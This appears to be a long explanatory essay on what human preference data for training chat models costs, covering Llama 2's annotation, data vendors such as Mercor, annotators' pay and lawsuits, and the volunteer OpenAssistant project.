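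For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and saw two answers. The answers came from two variants of the model with different temperature settings, which kept them from being too alike. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words. The annotator had to choose one answer and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure").

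InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine answers to a single prompt, which reduced the reading needed for each comparison. Meta instead had its labellers compare only two answers, because this let it cover a wider range of prompts for the same effort.

Meta gave annotators separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. A guide to making a bomb can be helpful but unsafe, and with a single set of instructions, annotators would have had to decide which mattered more. On safety prompts, annotators tried to elicit an unsafe answer and then chose the safer of the two answers, as Anthropic had recommended. They also recorded whether each answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the safety pairs, neither was in 35%, and only the chosen one was in 18%. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

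The final count was 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, or about 100,000 a week. At four minutes each, that would keep about 170 people in full-time work for 14 weeks. The conversations were also longer than Anthropic's, with 3.9 turns on average instead of 3.0 and answers of 234 tokens instead of 88 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

### From a batch to a new model

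Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the annotators' grades by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin was larger when the annotator had marked a clearer preference. If the margin m is 1 and the chosen answer scores one point higher, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69, the same as for a tie without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin improved the helpfulness model, especially on pairs with a clear winner.

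From every batch Meta held back 1,000 comparisons for testing. The final reward models predicted the annotators' choices as follows:

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

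The overall figures look poor for more than a million comparisons because close pairs, which even the annotators were unsure about, pull them down. Touvron and colleagues argue that clear pairs matter most for improving the chat model. Close pairs nevertheless became more common in later batches, and they take an annotator at least as long to read as clear ones. Anthropic had left comparisons with the weakest grade out of its dataset.

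Reward model accuracy generally rose as the weekly data accumulated, and larger models did better with the same amount of data. Accuracy was still rising when collection ended, which Touvron and colleagues took as a sign that more annotation would help. It probably would, but the improvement could be expensive. In OpenAI's summary project, doubling the data raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. If Llama 2's reward models improved at the same rate, the next percentage point would have taken about 1.25 million more comparisons.

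Meta used the 14 batches to train five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For the first four, it used rejection sampling and trained the chat model on the selected answers. For the fifth, it added a conventional reinforcement learning stage. On the largest model, this stage ran for 200 to 400 steps of about five and a half minutes each, or roughly 18 to 37 hours, so it fitted easily between weekly deliveries.

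Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on the best answers from the version before it. As a side effect, version three became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then mixed in the best answers from all earlier versions, which largely solved the problem. Touvron and colleagues published no figures for this, but it suggests that training only on the newest data can erase skills the model already had.

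Repeated rounds of annotation also made evaluation cheaper. Meta included answers from both the new model and the previous one in the next round, so the comparisons it was already buying for training also showed whether the new model was better. In a separate human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2-Chat beat the version of ChatGPT then available 36% of the time, tied 31.5% of the time and lost the remaining 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, so this near-even result covers only part of what people use such models for.

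### What the comparisons may have cost

Meta published no price. The available estimates run from under $1 million to about $8 million:

| Price per comparison | Total for 1,418,091 | Time it buys at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $0.67 | $0.95 million | 2 minutes |
| $1.30 | $1.84 million | 4 minutes |
| $5.64 (worked back from the total) | $8 million | 17 minutes |

*The Economics of Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) uses the first price, $0.67 per pair, which comes from a study of AI labels that a later section covers. Sarr rounds the dataset down to a million pairs and estimates that annotation would cost $670,000, or $300,000 at $0.30 per pair. He leaves out project management, quality control and the annotation platform, and he thinks such hidden costs can double or triple the total. Tripling the $0.95 million would give about $2.9 million.

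The $1.30 is Banerjee and colleagues' labour cost per sample, and it also excludes a vendor's margin. Both prices come from other projects, whose tasks may have been quicker or slower than Meta's.

The $8 million figure circulates as an estimate by Nathan Lambert, but its basis is unclear, so it is closer to hearsay. Lambert's chapter on preference data mentions the 14 stages of Llama 2's data collection but gives neither this total nor a way to calculate it.

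We can still work out what would have to be true for each total to be right, starting with the reading time. Two average answers came to about 470 tokens, or 350 words, which take about a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute. An annotator who had just held the conversation herself had already read the rest, but someone new to it would have had to read about 770 words in all, which takes a little over three minutes. Multi-turn conversations make the price of a comparison harder to estimate partly because several comparisons can share one reading of the conversation, or each can require a full reading.

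The annotator also had to write a prompt and choose a response. At $20 an hour, $0.67 pays for two minutes, which seems too short for all that, so the figure looks low, though it would pay for nearly five minutes at the $8.23 an hour that annotators in *PlaylistEval* earned. At four minutes per comparison and $20 an hour, labour alone comes to $1.9 million. If the vendor's margin, management and checking double this, and Meta threw away a fifth of what it bought, the total is $4.7 million. If each comparison took 419 seconds, the time people needed for two long answers in the span-marking study described earlier, the same assumptions give $8.3 million.

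The $8 million is therefore possible, but only if annotators read slowly and carefully and overheads were high. A total between $2 million and $8 million seems reasonable. Most of the uncertainty comes from the minutes per comparison and the vendor's margin, which Meta didn't publish.

Touvron and colleagues report that pretraining the whole Llama 2 family took 3.3 million GPU hours. At $2.50 an hour, the cloud price that Sarr uses, this would have cost $8.3 million, though Meta used its own machines and may have paid less. The preference data could have cost anywhere from about a ninth of that to nearly as much.

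### Did the data have to be fresh?

Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the chat model starts to write differently, and they considered it important to collect comparisons on the latest model before each new round of tuning. But they did not publish an experiment to show whether weekly batches work better, which would compare a chat model trained with 14 weekly batches to one trained with the same number of comparisons collected all at once.

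Meta's results give some indirect evidence that a reward model can fail on answers and instructions outside its training data. Meta tried two public reward models on its own test pairs. One, from the Open Assistant project, picked the annotators' choice 53.8% of the time for helpfulness and 53.4% for safety, barely better than guessing. The other scored 52.8% and 43.8%. GPT-4, with no training for the task, scored about 58% on both. The Open Assistant model reached 67.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, so it was not simply a bad model. But Meta's reward models also benefited from Meta's own guidelines and a strong chat model to start from, so we can't tell how much of the gap between them and the public models comes from stale answers.

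Old comparisons still seem safe to keep, though they may not be enough on their own. Meta started its reward models on public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, while it waited for its own comparisons. It later kept those datasets in the mixture because it saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar case for data collected independently of the model being trained, which are easier to gather and more diverse.

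The more recent tests on EuroLLM-9B and Phi-2, described in the first section, examined where the answers should come from, so they don't settle how often a developer needs to collect new human judgments.

Lambert, writing in 2026, still assumes that on-policy data is important, but he concedes that the need for it is "not well documented". In support, he cites *RewardBench 2*, a 2025 study by Malik and colleagues, and the repeated training stages of Llama 2 and early versions of Claude. He also uses "on-policy" loosely, to include answers from closely related models. By that definition, a developer needs comparisons of answers from roughly the right family of models, which is a much weaker requirement than a new batch every week.

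Teams still buy preference data in weekly batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of deliveries, with the team hoping to see improvement by the fourth or fifth. A team whose training isn't ready by then may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from models it doesn't trust. Lambert also says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

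## Mercor and the market for expert labellers

A data vendor recruits and tests annotators, explains the task to them, checks their work and pays them. Scale AI, which supplied labellers for OpenAI's early projects, is one of the largest vendors. Its rivals include Surge AI, Labelbox, Prolific, Toloka and Mercor. Some vendors recruit under other names. According to *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Scale runs Outlier for language work and Surge runs DataAnnotation. An annotator may therefore not know which company she works for or whose model she is judging.

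### One purchase

Lambert, who has dealt with vendors at two employers, describes a purchase from start to finish. The buyer first has to find a vendor willing to sell. When demand is high, vendors are short of good annotators and give priority to customers with large budgets or famous names, so newcomers have to wait. A well-known lab may even get a discount on its first batches.

Default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which matters to research groups that want to release their work. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action, and that some advertised customers they had never worked for. He names no vendors, so it is hard to tell how common these problems are.

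The two sides then agree on written instructions, which set priorities and cover awkward cases. For mathematics or programming, the buyer has to reserve annotators weeks ahead, because vendors schedule people much as AI labs schedule jobs on computing clusters. A buyer whose model is running late can't always postpone the labelling.

Once weekly deliveries begin, labels discarded during early calibration raise the effective price of the usable ones. Suppose a small contract of $500,000 has six equal batches, and the buyer discards half of each of the first two and a tenth of each of the rest. The buyer keeps 4.6 of the six batches, so each usable label costs about 30% more than the contract price per label.

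Buyers can waste good labels if they aren't ready to train on them. In Interconnects, Lambert describes a six-week purchase by Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, from when he worked there. The team bought comparisons of answers from models it was training. It had never done this with human preferences before, and its RLHF methods weren't good enough to produce meaningful gains on its evaluations, but it had to accept the remaining deliveries.

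Lambert blames the team's lack of preparation and doesn't complain about the labels. He expects developers to spend millions of dollars on data that never reach a final model, and regards this as a normal cost of the business. Besides the $500,000, then, a first-time buyer needs engineers who can train a model on the first batch within days, find out what is wrong with the data, and tell the vendor before the next batch arrives.

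### Where Mercor's money goes

Vendors rarely publish their accounts, but leaked documents show roughly how Mercor divides its customers' money. Three college dropouts founded the company in 2023 to find work for programmers. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, reports that the first client paid $500 a week for a developer and that the founders kept roughly 30%. Mercor now recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train and test AI models.

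In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

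*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays more of The Information's figures. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor keeps about the same share as its founders did on their first developer.

| Period | Gross revenue | Gross margin | Left after direct costs |
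|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $361 million | 27% | about $98 million |
| First half of 2026 | $614 million | 33%, if the second quarter was typical | about $200 million |
| Latest month before November 2026 | $250 million | 33%, if it hasn't changed | about $83 million |

Mercor still has to pay for its own staff, offices and computing out of the amounts in the last column, so they aren't profit. The company's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries.

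The monthly figure comes from a post by Foody, reported in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). He also said that Mercor had reached $3 billion in gross annualised revenue. This number, often called a run rate, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and it can far exceed what a growing company has earned. In June 2026, Mercor's run rate was $2 billion, so it took in about $167 million that month. That leaves $447 million for January to May, an average of $89 million a month, or a run rate of $1.1 billion.

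The $3 billion is also gross, so it includes the money Mercor pays contractors. At a 33% margin, Mercor would keep about $1 billion a year.

On 10 November 2026, Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) also reported the round and gave the previous valuation, from October 2025, as about $10 billion. The new valuation is about seven times the gross run rate but about 20 times the $1 billion or so that would be left after direct costs. According to NDTV, Surge is worth about $24 billion, and Scale was valued at about $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025.

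That price makes more sense if margins rise, and Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Lambert's essay in Interconnects gives a reason to doubt that forecast. Because vendors cannot lock contractors in, he expected much of the extra money from rising demand to go to the contractors instead of pushing vendors' margins above 50%, like Nvidia's. The rise in margin from 27% to 33% is slight evidence against his view, but 33% is still far below 56%.

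The forecast also assumes that Mercor's mix of customers will change. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects start-ups and large companies outside AI to bring in more revenue than the model developers by 2028. For now, Mercor could lose a large part of its revenue if two or three labs decided to hire their own annotators, as Google has begun to do.

Vendor revenue covers more than preference data. Mercor's customers also buy tests, training tasks and simulated workplaces, and no published figure separates comparisons from the rest. At the rough price of $4 per pair worked out in the first section, $614 million would pay for about 150 million pairs in six months. That is more than 100 times the size of Llama 2's whole dataset, so customers are almost certainly spending most of the money on something else.

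### From the crowd to the professions

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace for the older practice of buying labels from crowdworkers, closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Four years earlier, Anthropic had collected about 80% of its comparisons there.

Amazon gave no reason beyond an internal assessment. The worker and organiser Krista Pawloski said that the site had been in decline for years, as Amazon put less into improving it and workers left for its rivals (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Evidence that many workers were using language models probably hurt the site too. Demand for labelled data has since grown, but buyers now want selected workers with expert knowledge instead of an open crowd paid a few cents per task.

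Demand for expert labellers has grown partly because models have improved. A comparison is worth buying only if the annotator can tell which answer is better. Any careful reader could judge the clumsy summaries of Reddit posts that models wrote in 2019, but if a current model drafts two versions of a contract clause, a reader with no legal training may be able to judge little more than the tone.

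The voting rule from the first section requires a number of votes proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the chance that one annotator is right. If a lawyer picks the better clause 90% of the time and a general annotator 55% of the time, reaching the same confidence takes 0.64/0.01 = 64 times as many votes from general annotators. A lawyer at $125 an hour costs about six times as much as a general annotator at $20, so if both take equally long per label, the lawyer's labels cost about a tenth as much for the same confidence. General annotators are cheaper only if they are right more than 66% of the time.

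This calculation still overestimates the crowd's accuracy, because it assumes that people make independent mistakes. If most lay readers believe the same confidently stated error, extra votes only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Models have also taken over much of the easy work. According to Interconnects, Llama 3.1 had already reduced the market for human-written example answers, since the best models wrote them more reliably than people on all but the most specialised topics. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training work on Llama, said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences instead. AI judges have since become a cheap substitute for people in many of the easier comparisons, as a later section describes. Vendors can charge more for the remaining work because experts can do it reliably and models can't.

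The third reason is that developers increasingly train models on problems with checkable solutions. Experts can supply both the problems and a way to check the answers. A tax adviser might write a realistic request, attach the documents and list the points that a correct reply must contain. Such a list, called a rubric, can also reduce the number of labels needed. Programmers can build a training environment, a copy of an application in which a model practises a job while a program checks the result. Mercor announced in July 2026 that it would buy Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose.

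This kind of task also stays useful longer than a preference pair, which becomes outdated as models change. A lab can give the tax adviser's task to next year's model and grade the reply with the same rubric.

Foody, who has a commercial interest because he sells the tests, argues that demand will keep growing because the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work that nobody has yet tested models on. Some researchers think training environments could replace human feedback in certain areas. Mercor responds that complex, high-stakes fields such as law will still need human experts. Its purchase of Deeptune prepares it for either outcome.

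### Did labelling cost more than computing?

Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. But Lambert, writing in Interconnects at about the time the estimate covers, said human data could still look cheap next to the cost of GPUs. They disagree mostly because they count different things.

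For labelling, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated revenues of major vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they added up the cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. They acknowledge that the computing total excludes earlier experiments and the cost of building the data centres.

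The first sum is therefore much broader than the second. It covers everything the vendors sold to anyone, including labels for images, tests, failed experiments and unreleased models, while the second covers six successful runs. A like-for-like comparison would count only the labels that went into those six models.

Let s be the share of vendor revenue that paid for the six models, and let k be the developers' total computing cost for those models divided by the cost of the final runs. A fairer ratio would be

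3.1 × s / k.

If half the vendors' revenue paid for these models, the ratio is 1.55. If research and failed runs also tripled the computing cost, it drops to about 0.5. Labelling would cost less than the final runs alone if s were below 32%. These values of s and k are illustrations, because nobody has published the real ones. The estimate also understates labelling costs in one respect, because it leaves out annotators whom developers employed directly and probably some smaller vendors.

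Another way to check Zhu and Kang's estimate is to work out the cost per model. They quote a report that Scale alone earned about $870 million in 2024. If they used that figure, their labelling total was at least $870 million, or $145 million for each of the six models, and their computing total was at least $280 million, or $47 million for each. Lambert put the cost of data for fine-tuning a model at more than $10 million. That doesn't rule out $145 million, but the gap is large, and it is more likely that much of Scale's revenue had nothing to do with these models.

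Zhu and Kang's growth figures are even weaker. They report that labelling costs rose by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose by a factor of 1.3. If total spending on labels had grown 88-fold to about $1 billion, the whole industry would have earned only $11 million in 2023, yet Llama 2's comparisons alone probably cost between $2 million and $8 million.

Zhu and Kang attribute the factor of 88 largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to last. But Mercor was too small to move the total that far. Sacra, which estimates private companies' revenues, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $1 million at the end of 2023 and $34.6 million at the end of 2024. The later figure is about 4% of what Scale earned that year. Either the 2023 total leaves out most of the industry, or the factor is some kind of average in which a start-up growing from almost nothing counts as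 much as Scale. Either way, it doesn't measure how fast developers' spending grew.

The post ends with two small models whose developers published their training costs and the amount of data they used. Zhu and Kang assume that a human-made data point costs $100:

| Model | Training compute | Data points | Cost at $100 each | Price at which data and compute cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | 140,000 | $14 million | $3.57 |
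| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 | $60,000 | $0.60 |

They point out that data would still cost more than computing if the true price were $10. That is correct, but the $14 million is what MiniMax's data would have cost if people had made all of it, and MiniMax did not publish what it paid. A developer who takes problems from existing collections or has another model write the answers may pay far less than $3.57 each.

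The figures support only a more modest claim, that the labelling industry's revenue in 2024 was probably larger than the cost of the final training runs of a few leading models. That is still striking, since many people think of labelling as cheap. But it doesn't show that developers spent more on labels than on computing, and it is even weaker evidence about spending on preference pairs, which are only one of the things the vendors sold.

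### Pay and employment status

Annotators' pay ranges from the few cents that Mechanical Turk paid for a typical task to the $100 or more an hour that people with legal training can expect. An expert's yearly income is hard to predict from her hourly rate, though, because the work is irregular.

Mercor's figures suggest that pay is spread very unevenly. Foody writes of more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid" to train models. Two thirds of that month's $250 million is about $167 million, or $33 per member. Most of the five million must therefore have earned little or nothing that month, and many have probably only registered.

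Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, drawing on reporting by New York Magazine, describes very long shifts, inexperienced managers and contracts that end without warning. It also reports that in November 2025, contractors accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them another project at a much lower hourly rate. These press accounts don't show how typical such experiences are, but sudden endings fit the way developers buy data. A six-week contract gives annotators six weeks of work, and if the developer pauses or changes its instructions, the vendor has nothing for them to do.

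Mechanical Turk, Amazon's older marketplace, was no more secure for workers. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes that she relied on it full-time after an illness forced her to work from home in 2015. Amazon and its supporters have argued that the site was never meant to provide a full-time job. Others have said that workers chose to accept the pay, but Kauffman replies that she had no meaningful choice.

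Most of the legal disputes concern whether annotators are employees or independent contractors. In the United States, an employer pays part of an employee's payroll taxes and often owes overtime and benefits, while contractors have to cover these themselves. A suit filed against Mercor in May 2026 alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 workers as contractors (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). A similar suit from July was brought on behalf of thousands of students and others who trained models (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*). The courts have not yet ruled on either claim.

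King & Siegel, an employment law firm, reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that Scale has already agreed to settle such a case for $12.5 million. That is about 1.4% of Scale's reported 2024 revenue, so Scale can easily afford the payment itself.

Mercor would pay more for labour if it had to treat annotators as employees. If the increase were 10% and Mercor couldn't raise its prices, its gross margin would fall from 33% to about 27%, where it was in 2025.

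Good quality control makes this risk worse. In the July case, the company is accused of controlling its workers' assignments, pay and methods, which would be evidence that they are employees. Close supervision seems to have given OpenAI better labels in 2020, but it also makes it harder for a vendor to argue that its annotators run their own businesses. According to The Next Web, European governments have until December 2026 to pass national rules on the employment status of platform workers, including people who do small online tasks.

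### The 2026 data breach

Mercor also holds a great deal of information about the people it recruits. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *Mercor.io Corporation Under Investigation for Data Breach of Records* (2026) reports that on 27 March 2026 an attacker tampered with two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. It adds that a criminal group later claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data. The law firm was looking for clients to sue Mercor, but Mercor itself confirmed on 31 March that the attack had affected it, along with thousands of other companies.

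Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions against Mercor by late April. According to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*, one of the suits claims that a breach exposed the data of more than 40,000 people. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, the exposed material included job interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

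Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits", that it complies with all relevant laws, and that it acted quickly to fix the security problem.

Screenshots are an obvious way to catch annotators who use a language model to do their work. But every such check also creates more data that could be stolen, and the annotators bear much of that risk.

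The customers worried instead about revealing to other labs how they train their models. A vendor that works for several competing labs knows what each asks experts to write and judge, and therefore which skills each is trying to improve. Futurism suggests that Meta and Mercor feared this kind of exposure above all. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, and 茄子 reported in late July that the work had not resumed.

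## OpenAssistant: volunteers in place of paid workers

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the people who do the work. OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, asked the public to do similar work without pay. The Decoder dates its start to December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. Yannic Kilcher, who helped lead the project and publicised it on his YouTube channel, said on the Super Data Science Podcast (*SDS 733*, 2023) that open-source developers then lacked good base models and, above all, human data to train them on.

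### How a conversation grew

Paid annotators usually just compare model-written answers, but OpenAssistant's volunteers also wrote most of the answers themselves. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that split this work into small tasks, so that someone who left after five minutes still contributed something usable.

The site stored its data as conversation trees. A tree starts with one prompt, and any message in it can have several alternative replies. Suppose a volunteer asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and two others each write an answer as the assistant. Another volunteer, writing as the user, adds a follow-up to each answer, and each follow-up gets two answers. The tree has 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 messages, and each path from the first prompt to a final answer reads as a normal conversation.

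Volunteers could choose a task or let the site pick one at random, weighted toward the tasks most needed. Besides writing prompts, answers and follow-ups, they could rate or rank what others had written. To rate a message, they checked it for spam and rule-breaking and scored qualities such as helpfulness and politeness. To rank answers, they read all the answers to one message and dragged them into order.

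A tree had to meet set conditions before it could move to the next stage. Under the settings published with the paper, three people had to review the opening prompt before anyone could reply to it, and each later message also needed three reviewers. The site deleted a reply that collected more than four red flags, and it stopped a tree if more than 25 people skipped replying to one of its messages. The target size was nine messages per tree, and each answer had to appear in three rankings.

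The nine messages in the wine-stain tree need nine writing tasks and 27 reviews. The tree has three places where two answers compete, and three people rank the answers at each, which adds nine rankings. That makes 45 tasks for three preference pairs, or 15 per pair. The tree also contains six example answers, so the labour wasn't all for the pairs, but a developer who wanted only preferences could get three votes on a pair of model answers with three tasks.

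### Merging the rankings

Volunteers often ranked the same answers differently. OpenAssistant merged their rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For every pair of answers, the method counts how many people prefer each one. It then accepts these results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradicts those already accepted.

Suppose nine people rank three answers. Four choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. Seven people then prefer B to C, six prefer A to B, and five prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle. The method accepts B over C, then A over B, and skips C over A, which would complete the cycle. The merged order is A, B, C.

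If there are only three rankings and each volunteer picks a different one of those orders, every majority is two to one, so the votes don't show which majority to skip. This hardly mattered under the published settings, because a message could have at most two replies and merging the rankings was just a majority vote of three.

### What 13,500 people produced

Kilcher and colleagues report these totals:

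| | Number |
|---|---|
| Volunteers | over 13,500 |
| Tasks completed | over 625,000 |
| Messages | 161,443, of which people wrote 152,867 |
| Quality ratings | 461,292 |
| Trees | 66,497 |
| Trees with only an opening prompt, waiting for selection | 52,159 |
| Completed trees | 10,968, with 92,365 messages |

Almost four fifths of the 66,497 conversation trees mentioned in The Decoder's article about the release are single prompts that nobody had answered. Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers had to hold a lottery to decide which ones would continue. Kilcher (2023), in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, counts "over 600k human-generated data points", probably by adding the messages to the ratings, which together come to 622,735.

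The dataset would contain about 33,000 pairs if every completed tree held three. That is roughly half the number OpenAI released with its summary project and just over 2% of Llama 2's total. The estimate is rough because the organisers changed the settings during collection.

If a task took two minutes on average, which is a guess, the volunteers gave about 20,800 hours. At $20 an hour, this work would have cost about $417,000, somewhat less than a small vendor contract. Such contracts often forbid publishing all the data, but the volunteers gave the project the right to do so. Anyone can download the conversations, which cover 35 languages, and train on them.

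### Points and a public cause

The site awarded points for each task, with more for harder ones such as writing an answer. Points raised a volunteer's level and place on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points for an answer came later and depended on other people. The writer earned more if they ranked the answer highly and could lose points if they marked it as spam.

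This resembles the bonus for passing checks described earlier, except that other volunteers do the checking and the reward is points instead of money. It works better for writing than for ranking, because volunteers can recognize a careless answer by reading it but can't tell a careless ranking from a careful one.

The effect of the points is hard to judge because the organisers didn't test the site without them. Many volunteers said they most enjoyed writing answers, the task that took the most effort. The goal of building an open version of ChatGPT probably attracted people too. Kilcher described the period to the podcast as "a time and place" with unusual momentum, when many people wanted such a model to exist.

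The organisers also surveyed volunteers through the project's Discord server and received 270 replies. More than 95% of respondents were glad they had contributed, and 62% found the tasks enjoyable. However, 41% found them repetitive, and only 59% agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of high quality. OpenAssistant was the first community project for 41% of respondents.

These answers come from about 2% of the volunteers, and people who had lost interest were unlikely to be reading the chat server. The paper also reports that 89.1% of annotators identified as male and their median age was 26. Those figures appear to come from the same survey, so they describe the active volunteers better than they describe all 13,500.

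Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of heavy users had contributed a significant part of OpenAssistant's dataset, and they warn that the data may over-represent those users' values and interests. An even split would have given each volunteer about 46 tasks, or an hour and a half of work at two minutes each. Paid work can be just as concentrated. About 20 people made roughly 80% of Anthropic's comparisons, but Anthropic had vetted them, whereas OpenAssistant's heavy users selected themselves.

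Most of the messages are in English or Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to well-known people in the Spanish machine-learning community who promoted the project.

### What still cost money and time

Using unpaid volunteers still required a lot of other work and resources. Developers had to build and maintain the website, and more than 200 people contributed to the project's code. Redmond AI donated computing power for training the models, and Stability AI and Hugging Face donated it for running them. LAION, a non-profit that works on open AI datasets, gave legal input and served as the website's official contact.

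Moderators reviewed messages that volunteers had reported. The moderators were far too few to read everything, so they used a second leaderboard, the Trollboard, which listed the users with the most reports, down-votes and negative labels. In a sample of 74,781 messages, moderation had removed 3,422, or about 4.6%.

An automatic filter couldn't have replaced the moderators. A program that detects toxic language gave deleted messages clearly higher scores than the others, but most deleted messages still scored low. Volunteers and moderators also rejected messages for factual errors or poor grammar, and the site had to delete every reply beneath a deleted message, however good it was.

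Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The organisers banned those they caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". The search catches only people who don't edit what they paste, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some ChatGPT text probably remains. A leaderboard gives volunteers some reason to pass tasks to a model, even though they aren't paid.

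### How the models did

The organisers used the conversations to train several open models of the time. The scores below are from 2023:

| Model | General language tests | Chat score from an AI judge | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | not given | 1110 | 72% |
| LLaMA 30B, trained on example answers | 68.0 | 979 | 20% |
| LLaMA 30B with RLHF | 68.5 | 1068 | 15% |
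| Falcon 40B, trained on top-ranked conversations | 74.0 | 1192 | 9% |

Falcon had scored 72.3 on the general tests before this training, so it gained a little. Kilcher and colleagues write that their models consistently beat the originals, but in their results the smaller Pythia model fell from 60.33 to 60.28. Falcon's chat score is above ChatGPT's even though Falcon solved far fewer programming problems, which is a reason not to rely much on the AI judge.

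RLHF raised LLaMA's chat score but lowered its programming score. OpenAI had reported much more uniform gains for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the choice of answers to rank explains part of the difference. OpenAI's labellers ranked answers from the model being trained, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers that people wrote. OpenAssistant's reward model therefore learned to tell good human writing from bad, but then had to score a language model's writing.

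The smaller dataset or the training settings could also have contributed, and they didn't test their explanation, but it is plausible. It fits Meta's later result that an OpenAssistant reward model did barely better than guessing on Llama 2's answers. Kilcher and colleagues planned to collect rankings of their own models' answers, which would have required more work from the volunteers.

### Why collection stopped

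The organisers announced the end of the project on 24 October 2023, about ten months after it began. The programmer Simon Willison summarised the announcement in *OpenAssistant is Completed*. He reports that the organisers considered the project a success because other teams had trained on the data, but could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. Kilcher told the Super Data Science Podcast that interest had waned and people had moved on. LAION later pointed readers to a final version of the dataset, oasst2.

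A project like OpenAssistant spends roughly as much on servers and moderators in a quiet month as in a busy one, so the overhead for each new label rises as volunteers leave. Kilcher thought OpenAssistant's lasting result would be its data, not its models. Example answers can stay useful for years, but preference pairs lose some of their value as models change.

### A public service that kept going

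In *The future of open human feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) consider how to sustain open feedback. They propose feedback loops that benefit both sides, in which people give feedback on specialised models they use themselves.

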